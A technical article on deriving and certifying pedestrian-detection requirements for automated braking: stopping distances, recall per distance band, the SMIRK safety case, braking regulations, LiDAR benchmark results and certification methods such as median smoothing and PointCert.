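Suppose a car travels at speed *v*. For *t* seconds after the LiDAR picks up a pedestrian, the computer processes the sweep, the planner reacts and the brakes build up pressure, while the car continues at full speed. It then slows at a constant rate *a*. Braking takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the whole stopping distance is

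$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a delay of 0.5 s before braking and firm braking at 6 m/s² on dry asphalt, a car at 50 km/h needs 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 m to stop. At 100 km/h it needs 13.9 + 64.3 = 78 m. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the distances grow to 31 m and 110 m.

A car that starts to brake *x* metres too late reaches the pedestrian at a speed of $\sqrt{2ax}$, where *a* is its deceleration. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 m in one sweep, so if it brakes one sweep late, it hits the pedestrian at 15 km/h instead of stopping. If it brakes five sweeps late, it has travelled 6.9 m too far and hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h. A few frames just before the last point where the car can still stop therefore matter more than dozens of frames further out.

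### Time to confirm a track

Planners don't usually brake hard for a single box, because detectors produce too many false ones. Suppose the tracker confirms a pedestrian after three detections within five sweeps. At ten sweeps a second, confirmation takes up to half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels another 6.9 m, so detection has to begin about 30 m away.

| Speed | Dry road: stopping distance | Dry road: detection must begin | Wet road: stopping distance | Wet road: detection must begin |
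|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 14 m | 13 m | 17 m |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 30 m | 31 m | 38 m |
| 70 km/h | 41 m | 51 m | 57 m | 67 m |
| 100 km/h | 78 m | 92 m | 110 m | 124 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car has 10 m to spare on a dry road, or about seven sweeps. On a wet road it has 2 m, or one sweep.

If the detector finds the pedestrian in each frame with probability *r*, and misses are independent, the tracker gets at least three hits in five frames with probability

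$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}r^k(1-r)^{5-k}.$$

A recall of 0.9 gives *P* = 0.991, 0.8 gives 0.942 and 0.7 gives 0.837. These values assume that misses are independent across frames, which is a strong assumption. If the detector misses the same tenth of pedestrians in every frame, recall is still 0.9 but *P* falls from 0.991 to 0.9.

Whether 0.991 is enough depends on the claim higher up in the safety case. Suppose a car encounters a pedestrian stepping out at the limit once in 1,000 hours, and the company accepts one resulting collision in 10 million hours. Confirmation can then fail in at most one of every 10,000 such encounters, which requires a recall of about 0.978 even if misses are independent.

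### Requirements for a 50 km/h street

The table below applies to a car that drives at up to 50 km/h on dry and wet roads. Each distance band must meet its own minimum recall, whereas the stop-sign requirement averaged recall over all distances up to 80 m.

| Distance to the pedestrian | What the car has to do | Recall per frame | Sideways position error | Longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
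| Over 38 m | Nothing yet, though early detections give it spare frames | No minimum | No limit | No limit |
| 31–38 m | Confirm the pedestrian in time to stop on a wet road | 0.90 | 0.5 m | 2 |
| 23–31 m | Confirm the pedestrian in time to stop on a dry road | 0.90 | 0.5 m | 2 |
| Under 23 m | Keep the track while braking, and brake as early as possible for anyone who has only just appeared | 0.99 | 0.5 m | 1 |

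The tracker needs three hits in five frames to confirm a person, so the middle bands allow at most two misses. The stricter collision target above would raise the required recall from 0.90 to 0.98. Within 23 m, the car can no longer stop in time for a newly detected person, so each missed frame adds to the impact speed. At a recall of 0.99, the tracker would confirm 97% of people in the first three sweeps, compared with 73% at 0.90. The figures in the last row are a judgement, but they are reasonable because people that close return many points.

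The position limit applies to sideways error, because that determines whether the pedestrian is in the car's path. A half-metre error along the road equals only 0.04 seconds of driving.

### Pedestrians at a crossing, 50 m away

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derived a requirement of this kind for a camera. Because the car has to stop at a crossing if somebody is using it, they conclude that the detector must find pedestrians on or close to the crossing when the car is 50 m away. It should detect each person in at least four frames out of five and place them within 50 cm of their true position.

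The 50 m limit is meant to allow a comfortable stop from 60 km/h on a damp road, where Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car loses about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, the car stops in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, which takes 25 m. It would cover 50 m in three seconds only if it didn't slow down. The limit is still usable, since the other 25 m would allow 1.5 seconds for processing and confirmation, but anyone adapting it to another speed should start from the formula.

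They allow one miss in five because the car's limited computing power may leave some objects unidentified in some frames, and because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. They justify the 50 cm only as a sufficient safety margin. Their camera takes 30 images a second, so five frames last 0.17 seconds. For a LiDAR at ten sweeps a second, five sweeps last half a second, and the car travels three times as far during each miss.

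They then trained a detector on JAAD, a public collection of videos filmed from cars, and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over several levels of false detections. The rate was 47% for unobstructed pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall and 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, an adult 50 m away would be 54 pixels tall, so the requirement applies in the size range where this detector had the higher miss rate.

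Gauerhof and colleagues couldn't check the one-in-five rule, because they had no software pipeline for testing it on sequences. They also found that most people in JAAD are much closer to the car than 50 m, which makes the dataset unsuitable for this requirement.

### SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adapts these requirements for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. The paper presents a complete safety case for SMIRK's machine-learning component, one of the few in which outsiders can check every number. SMIRK assists a driver on empty country roads at up to 70 km/h, by day and in clear weather, with at most one pedestrian in view.

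SMIRK's radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m limit in most of the requirements.

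The results below come from an independent test on simulated images of three people who did not appear in the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
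| Five-image windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates recall, because Borg and colleagues divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The complete component detects the pedestrian in about 98% of the images that contain one. Position error is not a problem in the simulator, where the largest was 12.8 cm.

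For the last row, the written requirement is that 99% of windows have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may have two or more. But the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

That row also shows that the misses are not independent. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK misses about 2% of pedestrians within 80 m. If misses were independent at that rate, 0.4% of windows would contain two or more, but the actual share is six times as high.

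In 25 simulated encounters, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time but still hit two pedestrians. One of them started 20 m away and ran towards a car going 16 m/s. Braking from that speed at 6 m/s² takes 21 m, so the car would have hit the pedestrian even if they had stood still, and no recall requirement could have prevented the collision.

### What pedestrian-braking rules test

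Regulators and consumer groups already test whether ordinary cars brake for pedestrians, so their test speeds are a natural comparison.

| Rule | Car speeds for pedestrian braking | Conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 (United States) | Up to 45 mph (72 km/h) | Day and night; the car must not touch the dummy | Final rule from 2024; the regulator has proposed a later deadline |
| UN Regulation No. 152 | 20 to 60 km/h | Daylight, dummy crossing at 5 km/h; a slowed impact is allowed at higher speeds | Part of type-approval where countries apply it |
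| Euro NCAP | Up to 60 km/h for people crossing | Day and night, including a child who runs out from behind parked cars | Voluntary rating, with a new scheme since 2026 |

The European Union's General Safety Regulation requires every new car from July 2026 to be able to brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. The United States is moving more slowly. In late November 2026, NHTSA announced a two-year extension in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the extension is still a proposal, which would move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's head said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". A road safety group called the delay unnecessary and noted that the government is meanwhile speeding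 up the deployment of driverless cars that depend on automatic braking.

According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have now fitted automatic braking to nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. But a vehicle can have automatic braking and still fail a pedestrian test at 45 mph. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* reports track tests of pedestrian warnings in eleven vehicles at 40 km/h. No pattern held across the vehicles, and the same vehicle could behave differently when the light or the pedestrian's direction changed. Some took longer to detect a pedestrian who was not crossing.

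At 45 mph on a dry road, the formula gives a stopping distance of 44 m, and detection has to begin at 54 m. All three sets of tests use a dry surface, so passing them is no evidence for the 38 m that a car needs at 50 km/h on a wet road. None of them requires automatic braking for a pedestrian at 100 km/h, so a company that wants to drive at that speed where people may be on the road has to produce its own evidence for detection at 92 m and beyond.

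### What LiDAR detectors achieve

The number of LiDAR points on a pedestrian falls with the square of the distance. If the beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, an adult 1.8 m tall and 0.6 m wide gets at most about 49 points at 30 m and five at 92 m.

Vertical beam spacing varies a lot between sensors. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, compared four roadside LiDARs and found that the advertised number of beams is a poor guide to how many cross the target. Their 16-beam sensor has beams 2° apart, so an adult at 30 m, who spans 3.4° vertically, is crossed by one or two of them. Their 80-beam sensor concentrates its beams where the road users are, which puts about three times as many on the target as even spacing would. A recall requirement by distance therefore holds for one sensor in one mounting position, and a company that changes the LiDAR has to measure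 again.

In *AevaScenes*, Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent figures for pedestrians. Most of the team work for Aeva, which makes the LiDARs they used. They tested four detectors on 10,000 frames and counted a pedestrian as found if the predicted box's centre was within 1 m of the true centre. The table gives average precision (AP) for all pedestrians, standing and moving, first with a single sweep as input and then with five sweeps combined.

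| Detector | 0–100 m | 100–200 m | 200–400 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.12 / 0.46 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| DSVT | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.26 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
| VoxelNeXt | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.23 |
| TransFusion | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.41 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.13 |

A car at 100 km/h on a wet road has to start detecting people at 124 m, where the best single-sweep AP is 0.46. The table is much less informative for city driving, because every distance that matters at 50 km/h falls in the first column, which also includes people 90 m away. VoxelNeXt's AP of 0.77 in that column shows only that it can reach a recall of at least 0.77 at some confidence threshold. It may well reach 0.90 at 35 m, but these figures can't confirm that.

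The five-sweep results are better, but Narasimhan and colleagues note that collecting five sweeps takes half a second, in which a vehicle at 60 mph travels about 13 m. The earlier sweeps contain no points from someone who has just stepped out from behind a van, so the single-sweep figures apply in that case. Their own tracker, which uses no machine learning, needs three hits to confirm an object within 50 m and two between 50 and 300 m, so the three hits assumed above are realistic.

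Aeva's sensors also measure how fast each point moves towards or away from the car, and adding this speed to a single sweep raised TransFusion's AP for moving pedestrians within 100 m from 0.02 to 0.38. But a person crossing the road moves almost at right angles to the line of sight. Someone 40 m ahead and 3 m to the side who walks across at 1.4 m/s approaches the sensor at only 0.1 m/s. Narasimhan and colleagues describe this limitation, and their tracker ignores anything slower than 0.7 m/s. The improvement is therefore likely to be smallest for the pedestrian in this example.

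Other recent work points to weak pedestrian detection even at short range. *Class-Adaptive Cooperative Perception for Multi-Class LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in V2X Systems* (2026) combined LiDAR data from several vehicles and roadside units and found that AP for pedestrians stayed between about 10% and 16% at every distance. It attributes this to people being so small that they return few points even nearby. *Walking Further* (2026) reports that serious difficulty begins at 30 m, the distance at which a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road has to begin detecting pedestrians. These results can't be ranked against Aeva's because the sensors, datasets and matching rules differ, but none supports a claim of 0.90 recall between 31 and 38 m.

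Benchmarks also leave out some of the hardest cases. Narasimhan and colleagues exclude people with fewer than five lidar points. Cui and colleagues accept a frame only if the target has at least 40 points, because they couldn't reliably place a box around fewer. Neither choice is unreasonable for comparing detectors or sensors. In a safety case, however, the company has to count a person in a dark coat who returns four points as a miss.

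*CLOCs-R* (2026) sets out a more suitable format for evaluating car detection, with recall reported separately for 0–30 m, 30–50 m, 50–100 m and 100–200 m. It also scores boxes by the distance between centres, because small position errors at long range would dominate a score based on overlap. For detecting pedestrians from a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, the bands would have to be narrower, and the evaluation would also need single-sweep results and a stated rule for people with very few points. A company would need those figures before it computed any certificates, since certified recall can't be higher than ordinary recall on the same frames.

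### Pedestrians hidden by parked cars

The distances so far assume that the sensor can see the pedestrian. Someone who comes out from behind a van may become visible much later. Suppose the person walks at speed *u* and is in view for the last *y* metres before reaching the car's path. In the worst case, the two would arrive at the same moment. The car is then *vy/u* metres away when the person appears, and with a total delay *T* for processing and confirmation it can stop only if

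$$\frac{v}{2a}\le \frac{y}{u}-T.$$

For a pedestrian walking at *u* = 5 km/h, a delay of *T* = 1 s before braking and a dry road, the car can drive at up to 50 km/h if the pedestrian walks 3 m in view before reaching its path. If the pedestrian is in view for only 2 m, the limit is 19 km/h. Below 1.4 m, the car can't stop in time at any speed, although a slower car still does less harm. A recall of 0.99 at close range is useful because it lets the tracker confirm the pedestrian after three sweeps instead of five, which raises the limit for 2 m from 19 to 28 km/h. Reducing the risk further requires a lower speed or more room beside the parked cars.

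Partly hidden people are also harder to detect. In Gauerhof and colleagues' test, the miss rate for pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall rose from 8% to 26% when more than three quarters of the body was hidden. Borg and colleagues' category for occluded pedestrians contains people cut off by the edge of the image, and the complete component found 78% of them. Their simulated road has no parked vans, so this figure can't replace a test with real obstructions.

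### Children

A child 1.1 m tall and 0.4 m wide has about 40% of an adult's area, so at 35 m the LiDAR described above would return about 15 points from the child and 36 from the adult. A detector that needs 15 points would have barely enough to detect the child at that distance, which is where the wet-road requirement applies.

Borg and colleagues kept their one simulated child out of the training data and used it only in the final test. The component found the child in 99.4% of the frames within 80 m, but in only 76% beyond 80 m. They report recall for children separately, as any safety case should. If one pedestrian in ten in a test set is a child, a detector that finds 95% of adults and half the children has an overall recall of 0.905 and passes a requirement of 0.90.

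### People beside the road

A recall requirement has to cover people near the car's path as well as those already in it, because they can enter it before the car arrives. At 50 km/h, a car travels 30 m in 2.2 seconds. In that time a person walking at 5 km/h covers 3 m, and one running at 15 km/h covers 9 m, so the detector has to find people who are still on the pavement.

Gauerhof and colleagues assume that everyone within 1 m of the crossing is about to cross, and that nobody further away will cross before the car arrives. They call the first assumption conservative, since the car will sometimes stop for people who are only waiting. But the second isn't conservative, because a car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to cover the last 50 m, and a pedestrian can walk about 4 m in that time.

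To avoid stopping for everyone on the pavement, the car has to tell who is walking towards the road, and a position error of 50 cm is too large for that. A person walking at 5 km/h moves 56 cm in the 0.4 s between the first and fifth sweeps. If the first and last positions are each 50 cm off in opposite directions, somebody standing still appears to move at 2.5 m/s. The sideways error in single frames would have to be nearer 10 or 15 cm, unless it stays the same from frame to frame and cancels out.

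### The cost of false detections

Lowering the confidence threshold to raise recall also makes the car brake more often when nothing is there. Suppose another car follows one second behind at 50 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the autonomous car brakes at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian who doesn't exist, and the following car then brakes just as hard, the following car still hits it at about 32 km/h.

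Borg and colleagues treat such "ghost braking" as a separate hazard. They rate it slightly less severe than missing a pedestrian but far harder to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK missed but can't undo an emergency stop. In a driverless car nobody can do either, so a company developing one can't copy these ratings.

The three-in-five rule removes most random false detections. If the detector reports a false pedestrian at a particular spot in one sweep out of 100, the tracker confirms one there about once every 4.6 hours. At one sweep out of 1,000, that happens about once every 4,600 hours. But a bush that resembles a person tends to do so in every sweep, so the tracker will confirm it just as it would a pedestrian.

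SMIRK's anomaly detector is meant for such cases. It rejected every cube and pyramid in the final test, and the rate of false detections within 80 m fell from 0.21% to 0.015%. But it also rejected 2,762 images in which the pedestrian detector had correctly found a person, all within 50 m. Of these, 2,546 showed the only man in the final test, a construction worker, whereas the men in the training data wore casual or business clothes. SMIRK also never re-evaluates an object after rejecting it, so a road worker rejected in one frame stays rejected for the rest of the encounter. The overall miss rate within 50 m was still only 3.2%, less than half the permitted 7%.

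## What a certificate for a 3D detector states

Suppose a company has measured recall for pedestrians between 31 and 38 m and now runs a verification tool on the same frames. For one pedestrian, the tool prints "certified". Before the company uses that result in its safety case, it has to establish which object the tool checked, which property of the output had to hold, which changes to the point cloud the tool allowed, how certain the result is, and which software the tool ran.

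| Item | Entry for one pedestrian | What a vague entry could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The adult whose annotated box is 35 m ahead | The tool may handle only cars, or check whichever box scores highest |
| Output property *φ* | A "pedestrian" box with a confidence of at least 0.5 and its centre within 0.5 m sideways of the true one | A confident box could lie anywhere |
| Perturbation set *S(x)* | Each of the person's 28 points moves by at most 2 cm; no point appears or disappears | Rain and dark clothes remove points, so they fall outside the set |
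| Confidence | If the property can fail within *S(x)*, the method issues a certificate with probability at most 5% | A reader may take "95%" for the detector's recall |
| Software | The release that runs in the car, including its preprocessing and number format | The proof may concern the network before export |

### Certified recall in a distance band

Let a distance band contain *N* people, counted once per frame. Write $D_i=1$ if the detector finds person *i* in the recorded frame, and $C_i=1$ if the tool certifies that detection. Recall and certified recall for the band are then

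$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i,\qquad R_{\text{cert}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_iC_i\le R.$$

Certified recall can't be higher than recall, because a person the detector misses in the recorded frame adds nothing to either sum. If the band contains 200 people, the detector finds 184 of them, and the tool certifies 150, then recall is 0.92 and certified recall is 0.75.

Suppose engineers search *S(x)* for a harmful change for each of the other 34 people and find one for 14 of them. The share of people whom the detector would find under every change in the set is then between 0.75 and 0.85. For the remaining 20 people, either the search overlooked a harmful change or the proof was too loose.

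Both recall figures have to come from the same detector. Some certification methods add noise to the input, which creates a new detector. Its certified recall can be higher than the original detector's recall under attack but lower than the original's recall on clean frames. The 0.90 minimum for this band was set for ordinary recall, and 0.92 meets it. Whether a certified recall of 0.75 is enough depends on how often changes like those in *S(x)* occur on the road.

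### How COMMIT works

COMMIT, by Huang and colleagues, is the main published example of certification for 3D detection. It covers how the detector's output changes when the car ahead turns or is further away. The method needs only the detector's outputs, so it works for networks whose internals are too complicated to analyse.

Take one output number, such as the confidence *g(x, p)* for an image *x* and a point cloud *p*. The software adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and every point coordinate, runs the detector on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The median of the results becomes the new output, which is why the technique is called median smoothing. The noise has one standard deviation for the image, $\sigma_x$, and another for the point cloud, $\sigma_p$, because brightness and position have different scales. More generally, the *q*-quantile of the noisy results is

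$$h_q(x,p)=\sup\{\,y:\Pr[g(x+\delta_x,\,p+\delta_p)\le y]\le q\,\},$$

and the smoothed detector outputs $h_{0.5}$. For a box, it takes the median of each of the seven numbers separately.

Smoothing makes a guarantee possible because the noisy copies of two similar inputs overlap. If an image changes by at most $M_x$ and a point cloud by at most $M_p$, measured as Euclidean distances, the new median can't be lower than a certain quantile of the old results:

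$$h_{0.5}(\text{changed input})\ \ge\ h_{\underline q}(\text{original input}),\qquad \underline q=\Phi(-\rho),\qquad \rho^2=(M_x/\sigma_x)^2+(M_p/\sigma_p)^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\rho\ge 0$ is the size of the change relative to the noise. If $\rho$ is 0.5, for example, $\underline q$ is 0.31. So if at least 69% of the noisy copies of the original reach a confidence of 0.8, the median for the changed input is also at least 0.8.

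When a car turns through 60°, the image and the point cloud change far too much to apply this bound just once. Huang and colleagues therefore split the range from −30° to 30° into 600 steps of 0.1°, and the range from 10 to 15 m into 500 steps of 1 cm. They apply the bound within each step and keep the lowest result, which holds for the whole range.

Nobody can calculate the quantiles exactly, so the software estimates them from 1,000 noisy copies per step. For 95% confidence that all 600 steps are right, each step can have at most a 1 in 12,000 chance of being wrong (0.05/600). At that level, 1,000 copies can't establish any quantile below about 0.009, which limits $\rho$ to 2.35. If the input changes by more than that within a step, the method issues no certificate, however well the detector performs.

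### From box coordinates to overlap

The same reasoning gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the seven numbers that describe a box. Huang and colleagues turn these limits into a guaranteed IoU by dividing the smallest possible overlap with the true box by the largest possible union. They find the smallest overlap by drawing one convex outline around all the footprints the box could have and subtracting the part of the outlined area that lies outside the true footprint.

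If the size, height and direction of the box are known exactly and only its centre can move horizontally, their formula simplifies. With *A* for the area of the true footprint and *E* for the area of the outline outside it,

$$\mathrm{IoU}\ge\frac{A-E}{A+E}.$$

The bound is cautious because *E* includes area on all four sides, and a box can't stick out on all four at once. The table shows the effect when the centre may be off by up to 10 cm both along the road and across it.

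| Object | Footprint | Lowest IoU that can occur | IoU the formula guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8 m × 4.5 m | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Pedestrian | 0.6 m × 0.6 m | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The pedestrian's box always has an IoU above 0.5, but the formula can't certify even 0.3. A company that wants to certify pedestrians this way would do better to drop IoU from *φ*. The limits on the centre already prove that the sideways error is at most 10 cm, and the requirement for the 50 km/h street was 50 cm.

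### An assumption checked on images

The bound depends on the largest change in the input within each step, which can't be found by checking every angle because even a 0.1° step contains infinitely many. Huang and colleagues assume that, within a small enough step, no two positions of the car produce inputs further apart than the two endpoints do. They say the assumption is hard to prove, and support it with plots of randomly chosen pairs from six places in the simulator.

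The plots show distances between images, not between point clouds. They cover rotation intervals of 0.06°, narrower than the 0.1° steps in the certificates. For changes in distance, the intervals are 7 cm, wider than the certificates' 1 cm steps.

The assumption is more doubtful for LiDAR. A laser pulse might miss a car's thin aerial at both ends of a step but hit it in the middle, so that one echo jumps several metres from the wall behind the car to the aerial and back. Comparing only the endpoints would not reveal the jump. The distance between two point clouds is also defined only if they have the same number of points in matching order, which may not hold for a real sensor when a car turns. The 95% confidence covers only sampling error, so a safety case would need a separate argument that the assumption holds.

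### Results for a car 10 to 15 m ahead

Huang and colleagues tested four detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 62 scenarios for rotation and 62 for changes in distance, each with one car ahead. The scenarios used 15 starting positions and varied the car's colour and whether buildings or pedestrians stood nearby. Without perturbation, all four detectors found the car every time, in the same simulated town that their training frames came from.

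The table gives the share of scenarios certified over the full range, first for a confidence of at least 0.8 and then for an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation up to 30° either way: confidence / IoU | Distance from 10 to 15 m: confidence / IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81% / 0% | 27.42% / 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.00% / 53.23% | 61.29% / 48.39% |
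| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

SECOND, the only detector here that relies on LiDAR alone, has no certified detections at a confidence threshold of 0.8. At 0.5, its certified detection is 63% for rotation and 0% for distance, and at 0.2 it is 100% for both. In every scenario, a fine search through the angles and distances also found a point where the smoothed detector's confidence fell below 0.8, so the zeros at that threshold aren't caused by a loose proof. A company would have to check how many false detections SECOND produces at 0.2 before using that threshold.

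FocalsConv is certified to report a car at every angle up to 30°, but its box is never certified to reach an IoU of 0.5. At 30°, the search confirmed that the boxes do fall below 0.5. For angles up to 10°, it found no box below 0.5, yet the certified share was still 0%, so the proof is probably too loose there.

Huang and colleagues certify confidence and IoU separately, so their figures for CLOCs can't be read directly as certified recall. For changes in distance, one guarantee holds in 38 of the 62 scenarios (61.29%) and the other in 30 (48.39%). Both therefore hold together in at least 6 scenarios and at most 30, or about 10% to 48%.

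Smoothing itself has mixed effects. When the car turned by up to 30°, the original CLOCs kept a confidence of at least 0.8 under the search in only 3% of scenarios, compared with half for the smoothed version. For turns of up to 15°, the original stayed at or above 0.8 in every scenario, compared with 66% for the smoothed version.

SECOND's result for turns of up to 10° needs rechecking before anybody relies on it. In the main results, SECOND has a certified IoU of 0.5 in all 62 scenarios, but in a comparison of sampling methods it scores 0% on 15 of them. These results contradict each other unless the settings differed.

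These certificates do not cover the pedestrian who steps into the road. People appear in the scenarios only as background, the largest distance is 15 m, and all the data are simulated. The noise would also be a problem, because Huang and colleagues used standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.5. If coordinates are in metres, noise of that size moves each point by roughly 25 or 50 cm along each axis. A car remains recognisable, but the points from a person 50 cm wide would scatter over more than a metre.

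### Points that disappear

Median smoothing doesn't cover added or deleted points, because its distance compares clouds of equal size. PointCert, from Zhang and colleagues, does cover them, though it only classifies single objects. It uses each point's coordinates to assign the point to one of many small clouds, classifies each small cloud and takes a majority vote. Adding or deleting a point affects one vote, and moving a point affects at most two. Apart from a rule for ties, the number of changes that can't alter the result is

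$$t=\left\lfloor\frac{\text{votes for the winner}-\text{votes for the runner-up}}{2\tau}\right\rfloor,$$

where *τ* is 1 for additions or deletions and 2 if points may also move. The guarantee involves no random sampling, so it has no error probability. But to withstand 50 arbitrary changes, the winning label needs a lead of 200 votes, and therefore at least 200 small clouds with points in them.

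A pedestrian at a distance doesn't return that many points. With the same beam spacing as before, 0.2° by 0.4°, a person of width *w* and height *h* at distance *d* returns about

$$n(d)=\frac{w\,h}{d^2\,\Delta\theta\,\Delta\varphi}$$

points, with the two beam spacings Δ*θ* and Δ*φ* in radians. The table applies this to a person 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall. Its last column assumes the best case for PointCert, in which every point forms its own small cloud and every vote is correct.

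| Distance | Points on the person | Share lost if ten points disappear | Most deletions PointCert could tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 87 | 11% | 43 |
| 40 m | 22 | 45% | 11 |
| 80 m | 5 | All | 2 |

Beyond about 59 m, the person returns fewer than ten points, so no detector that uses a single LiDAR sweep can be certified against ten arbitrary deletions. The figures in the last column are also far too high, because no classifier can recognise a person from one point. A detector that needs 15 points could lose 72 at 20 m and seven at 40 m, but beyond 48 m the person returns fewer than 15.

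Letting *S(x)* remove a fixed percentage of an object's points makes more sense, because many physical causes work that way. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, removed 60% of an object's points to imitate a change in its color from white to black. At 40 m, that would reduce the person from 22 points to nine. The company would then have to report the percentage along with certified recall for each distance band, because "robust to missing points" is too vague on its own.

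### Proofs for camera detectors

Another way to obtain a certificate is to calculate, layer by layer, which outputs a network can produce for all inputs in *S(x)*. This needs no noise, but it becomes difficult as networks grow. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection task from the field's annual contest that uses a version of the camera detector YOLOv2 with its main part replaced by a much smaller network.

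The input is a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers, whereas a LiDAR sweep with 100,000 points has 300,000 coordinates. The network proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. The property holds if at least one of these 845 boxes still predicts the same object with enough confidence. The description includes no minimum overlap with the true box. The proof covers only the network's raw output, before the software removes duplicate boxes. The task ran in the contest's extended track because fewer than half of the participating teams voted to include it in the regular one.

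Removing duplicate boxes is one of the steps that make detectors hard to certify. When several boxes overlap, the software keeps the one with the highest score. If two boxes score 0.71 and 0.70, a tiny change in the input can reverse their order, and the final box then changes from one position to the other.

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, name this step as a main obstacle, along with matching boxes by IoU and predicting box coordinates. They judge that certified defences for object detection "are still at an early stage". Their camera detector limits how much its classification scores can change when the image changes. If a score can change by at most *L* times the size of the input change, a score of 0.7 stays above 0.5 until the input has changed by at least 0.2/*L*. But they leave the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained, and they test the detector against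 attacks without issuing certificates. Under attacks not used in training, the adversarially trained detector's mean average precision was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of a conventional detector trained the same way.

### Perturbation sets and real sensor errors

A shift of 2 cm is smaller than the stated range accuracy of two common LiDARs. The manufacturers' documents that Pham and colleagues consulted give 3 cm for the Ouster OS2 and 5 cm for the Velodyne HDL-64E. A company that wants *S(x)* to cover normal sensor error would therefore have to allow shifts of at least 3 or 5 cm for these models, and more if timing or calibration errors also matter.

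Whether median smoothing can certify such a set depends mostly on how many points may move. If each of *n* points moves by at most *s*, the point cloud changes by at most $s\sqrt n$. With 1,000 noisy copies, a single check at 95% confidence can cover a change of up to 2.75 times the standard deviation of the noise, provided that every copy gives an acceptable result. To cover a change of $s\sqrt n$, the noise therefore needs a standard deviation of at least $s\sqrt n/2.75$.

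| Points that may move | Largest shift per point | Change to the whole cloud | Smallest usable noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 22 points on a person at 40 m | 2 cm | 9 cm | 3.4 cm |
| The 22 points on a person at 40 m | 5 cm | 23 cm | 8.5 cm |
| All 100,000 points in the sweep | 2 cm | 6.3 m | 2.3 m |

Noise of a few centimetres leaves a person recognisable, so the first two rows are plausible. Noise of 2.3 m would make every pedestrian and most cars unrecognisable. This type of certificate therefore can't cover a perturbation set in which every point in the street moves by up to 2 cm. That set describes sensor error more realistically than one restricted to the pedestrian's own points, which assumes that the kerb, the parked van and the road surface stay exactly as recorded.

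Tests suggest that the rest of the scene shouldn't be ignored. Pham and colleagues randomly moved points by less than 2 cm and found that the number of obstacles a detector reported changed by up to 17.5%. Larger and more targeted shifts raised this to 23.5%, and removing as few as two points could reduce detection performance. The changes in obstacle count don't measure recall, because both misses and false detections can alter the count. In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) found that six detectors withstood random shifts in random directions, but not shifts of random points towards the centre of the object.

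Deliberately chosen shifts are much more harmful. Chandorkar and colleagues tested four detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, and measured how far average precision fell relative to its value on clean data. Shifting points reduced it more for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than for cars.

| Detector | Clean score, all classes (mAP) | Fall for cars | Fall for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
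|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 35.9 | 10.0% | 23.9% |
| CenterPoint | 58.0 | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9 | 20.2% | 38.9% |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 38.9% | 81.5% |

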